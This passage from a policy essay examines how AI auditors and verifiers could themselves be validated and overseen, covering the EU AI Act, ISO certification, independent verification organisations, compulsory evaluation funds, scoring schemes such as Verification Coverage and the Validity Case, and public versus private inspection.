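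CAISSI's independence would matter even more if either federal proposal passed. If the White House could influence the centre, it might affect which verifiers got a licence, or the standards they used, without interfering in any individual test. There have been similar doubts about the SEC's influence over the PCAOB, even though the PCAOB is funded by its own levy.

### Europe

The European Union has the most complete set of rules, but the main parts do not apply yet. Its AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including helping to decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and allow for human oversight.

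For most of these uses, however, the developer checks its own compliance. A company that sells software for deciding benefit claims, for example, does not need an outside body to approve it. The Act requires assessment by a notified body mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs such an assessment, as many medical devices do, or when the developer of certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, has not fully applied the EU's official technical standards.

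A national authority designates and oversees any notified body involved, as with medical devices, and the European Commission can investigate doubts about the body's competence. The body can suspend or withdraw a system's certificate. Developers that break the rules for high-risk systems can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The assessment methods depend on technical standards that European standards organisations have been slow to finish.

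The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives standards writers and notified bodies time to prepare. Until the duties apply, people assessed by such software will have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

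Companies can already seek a voluntary certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for *AI management systems*, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems, including the competence of their staff. National accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess certifiers, so an AI management certificate can have the same chain of oversight as a certificate for an electric kettle.

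The certificate covers matters much further from the final decision. An auditor might confirm that a benefits agency has a testing policy, a manager responsible for it and a record of every test. The agency could meet these requirements and still use software that overlooks a missing employer, because the standard does not require the auditor to reinvestigate any claims.

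## Proposals for validating and overseeing AI verifiers

Even an accredited and diligent auditor can use a test that measures the wrong thing, and most AI audit laws so far do not specify who would detect such errors. Several groups have proposed solutions. They broadly agree that someone other than the verifier should check its methods, but disagree about who should pay, how much evidence a system needs before it gets authority, and whether private firms or governments should do the checking.

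### Who validates the methods

An IVO might report that pupils get more answers right when they use an AI mathematics tutor sold to schools. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that shows what such a report could leave out. Among nearly a thousand high-school students, those with ordinary access to GPT-4 did better than the control group in practice sessions but worse after they lost access. A version with safeguards for tutoring largely avoided the later harm. An IVO that accurately counted correct answers in practice sessions could therefore approve a tool that left pupils worse at mathematics.

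Kalkar, Chowdhury, Schwartz and Waters argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that such an organization cannot credibly certify its own evaluators, methods or designation. They propose dividing these jobs among separate bodies, many of which do not yet exist for AI.

| Body | What it would do for the AI tutor |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Decide whether AI tutors need an outside evaluation |
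| Standards-setting body | Set minimum requirements for evaluations |
| Validation institution, such as a university laboratory | Study whether practice scores are a good measure of learning |
| Certification body | Test the skills of individual evaluators |
| Designation and oversight body | Decide which IVOs may evaluate tutors, and inspect their work |
| Arbitration authority | Settle disputes over what evidence the company must provide |
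| Skilled IVO panel | Give a second opinion if the company contests a finding |

Before testing, the IVO would have to record a plan stating its question, the version of the tutor, the pupils affected, its methods and the evidence it needs. It would have to justify any later change, so it could not quietly replace bad exam results with practice scores. The oversight body would decide whether the IVO's requests for information were proportionate. If the company refused a request, it would have to suggest an alternative, and the arbitration authority would make a binding decision.

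The oversight body would review a random sample of each IVO's work, along with high-stakes evaluations and any that attracted credible complaints, but it would never evaluate AI systems itself. An IVO that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments while the body reviewed its status. Kalkar and colleagues also want proficiency tests for evaluators, hidden among routine work where possible, like the blind samples in Houston's forensic laboratory.

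The design is less clear about who checks the oversight body. Kalkar and colleagues would have a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, and independent auditors examine its accounts each year. These are mainly checks on money, and Kalkar and colleagues describe no routine test of whether the oversight body can recognise a bad evaluation. A legislature could add one by having its audit office submit evaluations with known faults and count how many the oversight body catches.

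### When the evidence is missing

Suppose the tutor's maker knows that its records show pupils learning less. If an IVO can only pass or fail a product, and needs evidence to fail it, the company can pass by withholding the records. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result. The report would state separately what passed, what failed and what the IVO could not assess. The "insufficient evidence" result would also apply when records were missing but nobody had hidden them, as with the incomplete data that obstructed Michigan's state auditor.

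This third result would discourage secrecy only if someone acted on it. In their scheme, regulators, courts, insurers and buyers use the findings as evidence and decide what to do about them. If schools bought the tutor anyway, the company would lose nothing by hiding its records. The verification proposal adds a consequence for systems that make decisions, because those without enough evidence would not get decision authority.

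A cautious IVO might also report insufficient evidence whenever a clear answer would anger someone. The oversight body could look for this abuse by comparing how often different IVOs report insufficient evidence on similar products.

### Who pays and who assigns the work

At present, AI developers mostly decide which outside evaluators to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may bring in assessors at whatever stage and depth is most likely to produce meaningful results. The practical case for this is that developers know when a model is ready to test and which parts are risky, and can hire experts without waiting for a new law. But developers who choose their evaluators can also avoid those who find faults.

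Kalkar and colleagues would replace this choice with a compulsory fund, which would work as follows:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay a fee in advance, which is higher for more complex evaluations.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It operates under the oversight body but has separate governance, and neither companies nor IVOs help to run it.
3. The administrator divides the money among ordinary evaluations, a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, grants for better methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.
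4. Qualified IVOs bid by submitting evaluation plans. A committee first rules out inadequate plans and only then compares prices.
5. The committee assigns the work. The company may object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks the right qualifications, but it cannot choose the IVO it prefers.
6. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work.

An IVO would not be paid more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since either bonus would reward errors in one direction. Neither the company nor the original IVO could block spending from the reserve, so the administrator could order a repeat test even if both wanted to avoid one.

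There are precedents for having a company pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. Kalkar and colleagues also cite Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. Sometimes the authority appoints the reviewer and sometimes the firm does.

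The fund pays IVOs for following their plans rather than for accuracy. Gujarat's auditors could earn more if their readings matched someone else's repeat measurements. The AI fund could do the same wherever a second team can repeat the evaluation, using the reserve to pay for the repeats. Where evaluators have to use judgement, the fund would need to rely on quality reviews, which are meant to influence who gets the next assignment.

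Kalkar, Chowdhury, Schwartz and Waters all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a compulsory fund could bring work to organisations like theirs. Their argument against letting companies choose their own evaluators is still sound, but someone who doesn't stand to gain from the fund should set the fees.

Garcia and Siegel Singh make a similar proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit audit firms, assign them to audits and help new firms enter the market. The main difference is that companies would opt in to paying the fees.

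An opt-in scheme is easier to start but gives companies another way to apply pressure. If five companies each pay $4 million a year and one leaves after a harsh report, the clearinghouse loses a fifth of its income. The auditor who wrote the report may be safe, but the clearinghouse now has a reason to assign milder auditors to the other four.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the verifier | Main weakness |
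|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The developer | The developer | Lenient verifiers can win more work |
| Review ordered by a regulator | The company under review | The regulator or the company | Someone must decide when a review is justified |
| Opt-in clearinghouse | Companies that join | The clearinghouse | Companies can stay out or leave |
| Compulsory fund | Every company the law covers | The fund's committee | It needs a new law and several new institutions |

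A compulsory fund gives companies the least influence over their verifier. Until a legislature creates one, reviews ordered by a regulator would be a reasonable substitute, as long as the regulator chooses the reviewer.

### What a system must show first

Even a perfectly independent verifier needs to know what would justify giving a system authority. Konrad and colleagues propose to answer this with Verification Coverage, a set of six yes-or-no components. A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0. The overall score is the lowest of the six,

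VC = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₆),

so a single no withholds authority.

A city might use software that has passed strong tests to decide who gets help with heating bills, but give people no way to appeal a refusal.

| Component | What the assessor finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage: do real cases fall within the authorised use? | 98% of applications do | 1 |
| Verifier Strength: can someone check the decisions well? | A second program repeats every calculation, and staff reinvestigate 500 refusals a year | 1 |
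| Monitoring Maturity: would someone notice new failures? | Staff test a random sample every month | 1 |
| Accountability Clarity: is a named person or body responsible? | The head of the grants office is | 1 |
| Contestability: can people get reasons and appeal? | The letter gives no reasons, and there is no appeal | 0 |
| Revocation Readiness: are there set conditions for withdrawing the system? | The office must switch it off within a day if the error rate passes 3% | 1 |

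The software's lowest score is 0, so it gets no authority, even though its scores average 0.83. More testing would not help. If it refuses 20,000 people a year and is wrong about 1% of them, 200 people wrongly lose their grants. The staff's sample of 500 would include about five of these 200. An appeal would give the other 195 or so a chance to have the decision corrected.

Konrad and colleagues allow a weighted average for convenience, but only alongside the full set of scores. A deployment that receives a no cannot go ahead until someone redesigns and reassesses it. In the meantime, the city could still use its software to advise an official.

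Konrad and colleagues also rated the existing arrangements in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component. Every field has at least one low rating, so if low counts as a no, none would currently qualify under the rule. Medicine, for instance, would fail because of its weak monitoring. The researchers describe the ratings as illustrative, and they think the weakest component shows what to repair next. But an institution that adopted the rule now would have to withdraw a lot of software or put people back in charge of the decisions it makes.

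The yes-or-no scores also hide difficult choices, such as whether 90% of cases within the authorised use is enough for a yes, or whether a planted-fault test must show that the checks work. If an assessor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly marking each sound component as missing, about 26% of fully qualified systems will fail. Konrad and colleagues want independent assessors and a public record of their disagreements, which would help to expose such mistakes.

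Mukundan and colleagues propose a more searching test, the *Validity Case*. An institution would have to answer seven questions:

- What claim will support the decision?
- Do the observations support that meaning?
- What could undermine the inference?
- Why does the evidence apply to these people in this setting?
- How much reliance does it justify?
- Who must answer a challenge?
- When must reliance change?

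In one hypothetical case, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts they will leave within a year. The model made good predictions about past employees, but managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence. An assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, because people also leave jobs for better pay or because of bad working conditions. The assessor would also refuse to allow automatic rejection, because the model's record covers only people the employer hired and nobody has shown that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

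An assessor could reach four findings:

- *The claim has no defensible meaning.* The institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- *The claim makes sense but lacks evidence.* The institution must find more evidence, narrow the use or stop relying on it.
- *The evidence supports a limited use.* The institution may use the system only for that purpose, subject to other laws and continued monitoring.
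- *The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails.* The institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

The last finding would have been valuable during Robodebt, once tribunal members had ruled against income averaging.

Verification Coverage would be quicker to apply and easier to compare across systems, but the Validity Case is better at exposing a false link between a measurement and a decision. For example, the employer might get a yes for Verifier Strength because anyone can count how many employees leave, even though the count is weak evidence of diligence. Two careful assessors could still disagree about how much evidence a claim needs, and Mukundan and colleagues set no universal threshold. They call for research on whether assessors reach consistent conclusions and whether decisions improve. An institution could sensibly use the six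 components as a first screen and ask for a Validity Case only from systems that pass.

### Private firms or the state

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for licensed private verifiers. Fathom promotes these independent verification organisations (IVOs), so it has a stake in the debate. In its model, the government sets the outcomes that AI systems must achieve, licensed organisations compete to verify them, and companies opt in to get a trusted mark and more legal certainty. The model resembles an older idea called regulatory markets. One of that idea's main developers, Gillian Hadfield, gave the opening talk at Fathom's February 2026 workshop in Paris, according to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* (2026).

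Private firms can hire AI experts more easily than governments can, because the experts are expensive and governments often cap salaries. Competition could also encourage firms to develop better tests. But firms that need clients may compete by being lenient, particularly if a company can cite its licensed verifier's approval in court. Licensing limits this only if the government can detect lenient work, so even a private system needs some well-paid public experts.

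A public inspectorate has no clients to lose, and the law can give it powers that a contractor lacks, such as entering a building, demanding records and stopping a deployment. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in other industries and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. It suggests that private auditors under public supervision might be more efficient at reviewing security and company governance, and at testing models from the outside. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

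Arms control offers some support for using public inspectors. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) studied inspection arrangements in that field and recommended that governments oversee AI laboratories directly in the near term, while building international institutions for later. The comparison is only suggestive, because the study came out of a short online research project and because states that inspect each other's weapons are in a very different position from a government inspecting a company it can regulate.

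The main danger of a public inspectorate is political pressure. A government can cut its budget or replace its leaders, as the SEC did with the PCAOB. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have further weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They therefore prefer to have a federal body oversee private auditors. But a government that wanted milder audits could still put pressure on the body that assigns them.

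Both kinds of verifier can also become too close to the industry. A private evaluator may want more work from a developer, and a public inspector may want a job there. Inspectors who rely on a company to explain its technology may come to see risks as the company does, even if nobody offers them anything.

It therefore makes more sense to split the work between public inspectors and private firms than to give it all to either. Inspectors could handle dangerous abilities and confidential evidence, while firms ran well-understood tests that others could repeat. Governments can also have different organizations write a test and run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* offers nine criteria for choosing among four possible developers of tests: governments alone, governments working with contractors, outside groups with grants, and AI companies. A company may know best how its model could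 fail, but it should not be the only one to decide what counts as a pass.

When the government itself uses the AI, it would be better for the legislature or a court to license the IVO. A state that licensed an IVO to examine its own benefits software, for example, would be overseeing its own inspector.

### Checks that the verifier does not control

Virginia shows how a public audit office can help. The Virginia General Assembly has told the commission studying IVOs to consider, if it recommends them, whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) or another state agency could run the licensing scheme. The legislature's audit office has been examining VITA. In November 2025 it reported gaps in the state's register of AI systems, which VITA had developed (Virginia Mercury, *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows*, 2025). A year later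 it found that the state had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing AI risks (Mirshahi, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, 2026).

These findings are a good reason for legislators to hesitate before giving VITA the job. They also came from an office that answers to the legislature, while VITA belongs to the executive branch. Such an audit office can review a licensing agency without waiting for a complaint, but it can usually only recommend changes.

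Appeals can also reveal why software makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year and 3% of them appeal. Judges will see only 60 of the wrong refusals, which is too selective a group to reveal the overall error rate. But if 40 of those cases involve an employer who failed to report wages, they reveal a gap in the wage records. Someone has to collect the judges' reasons and look for such patterns. In Michigan, judges repeatedly found the faults, but the agency continued as before.

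Courts can go further by ordering an agency to stop, repay people or hand over evidence. But they are slow, and they often decline to order disclosure, as the disputes over DNA software showed. A law that made disclosure a condition of using AI for public decisions could give courts a clearer basis for ordering it.

Outside researchers may also find faults, if companies cannot sue them for looking. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted more legal protection for independent evaluators. An article in Just Security proposes a wider set of counterweights to companies and governments, including independent boards, campaign groups, university laboratories and user councils.

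Such groups can speak freely but may lack money and power. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, is a partial exception. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for six years of the board's work. This protects the board from a sudden funding cut, though it still needs Meta to top up the trust.

### What practitioners say

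In 2022 Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an early study of people who audit algorithms. They listed 438 people and 189 organisations that did such audits or closely related work, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey, and interviewed 10 leaders in the field. They found that audits were poorly defined, which made it hard to know what a company meant when it said its product had been audited.

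They recommended that lawmakers:

- require independent audits against clear standards;
- tell people when an algorithm is involved in decisions about them;
- require companies to disclose the main findings;
- take account of real harm, including through a standard way to report it;
- involve the people most likely to suffer harm;
- evaluate auditors and possibly accredit them.

People who work on audits are likely to favour more of them, so the study is better evidence about the state of the field than about whether audits work. Three years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) still described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

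Smith, McKenzie and Jones surveyed people about IVOs for the Virginia commission in 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues report some of the results. Respondents thought IVOs were useful mainly for high-risk systems, where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated technical expertise as the most important condition for a credible check. They also thought that IVOs combined with other safeguards would catch real harms at least as well as IVOs alone.

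Few IVOs had official status when the survey took place, so these answers reflect expectations rather than experience. They are still a reason not to replace appeals and public inspections with a market in certificates. Smith and colleagues also warned that an IVO that saw only what a developer chose to show it would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva fear that the close ties between evaluators and developers will produce an intellectual "monoculture". Evaluation firms could then all overlook the same harm, even if they were financially independent of the developer and of each other.

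This resembles correlated error between AI models, and hiring an eleventh firm from the same circle would not fix it. Kalkar and colleagues propose broadening the teams. An evaluation of the mathematics tutor might include teachers, experts on learning and people who know the particular schools. Waters proposes that people with disabilities help test whether AI tools are accessible, and that some tests take place in homes and workplaces. People with different backgrounds can still make the same mistakes, so an oversight body should still plant several kinds of faults and see which teams find each kind.

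### Objections to auditing as a remedy

An audit can make an unproven measure look reliable. If an IVO certifies the tutor because pupils got more practice answers right, schools may believe that it helps pupils learn, when they might have been more careful without the certificate. Bogen and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and that New York City's audits of hiring software appear too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

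Supporters can reply that other fields also began without good standards. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that financial auditing and product testing developed their standards and professional oversight over decades, usually after failures and crises. Waiting for perfect methods would leave companies to judge themselves.

This is a good argument for starting to audit, but not for issuing certificates whose meaning nobody has established. Kalkar and colleagues would introduce requirements gradually, make IVOs disclose when no reliable method exists, and require a public statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limitations. But many buyers will look only at the result. Where nobody has validated a method, an IVO should publish what it observed and issue no certificate. For the tutor, it could report that practice scores rose and that nobody had tested what pupils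 could do alone.

The other main objection is that more layers add cost and delay without improving accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker in which leading AI companies average about two months between model releases. If choosing an IVO took two weeks, a dispute over access three, testing four and the company's reply two, the evaluation would take 11 weeks, and the developer might have released another model by then.

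Whether overseeing a verifier is worth the money depends on how bad the verifier might be. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions a year, 2% are wrong, and each uncorrected error costs someone $500. Without a verifier, the errors would cost $1 million a year. A verifier that catches 80% of them would reduce that to $200,000. An overseer who costs $150,000 a year and raises the detection rate to 85% would save only another $50,000, which is less than the overseer costs.

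But if the verifier catches only 40% when everyone believes it catches 80%, the remaining harm is $600,000. An overseer who discovers this and gets the rate up to 80% saves $400,000. On these figures, the overseer is worth hiring if the chance that the verifier is this bad is more than about 38%. Inspecting only every third year would cut the average cost to $50,000 a year, but a bad verifier could then go unnoticed for up to three years.

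Proportionate rules would avoid much of the expense. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many AI tools need no independent verification, and that a developer's own tests are sometimes enough. An employer might need an IVO when a model screens job applicants but not when the same model drafts emails. One validation study of a method could also serve every IVO that uses it.

Evidence from other industries, such as comparisons of auditors the PCAOB can and cannot inspect, suggests that inspecting verifiers can improve their work. There is much less evidence about AI. A new layer of oversight is most likely to be worth adding if it examines something the previous layer did not, for example by redoing a random sample of evaluations from the beginning. A committee that only reads the finished reports will usually miss the same errors the evaluators missed, and the evaluators may take less care if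 they expect the committee to catch their mistakes.
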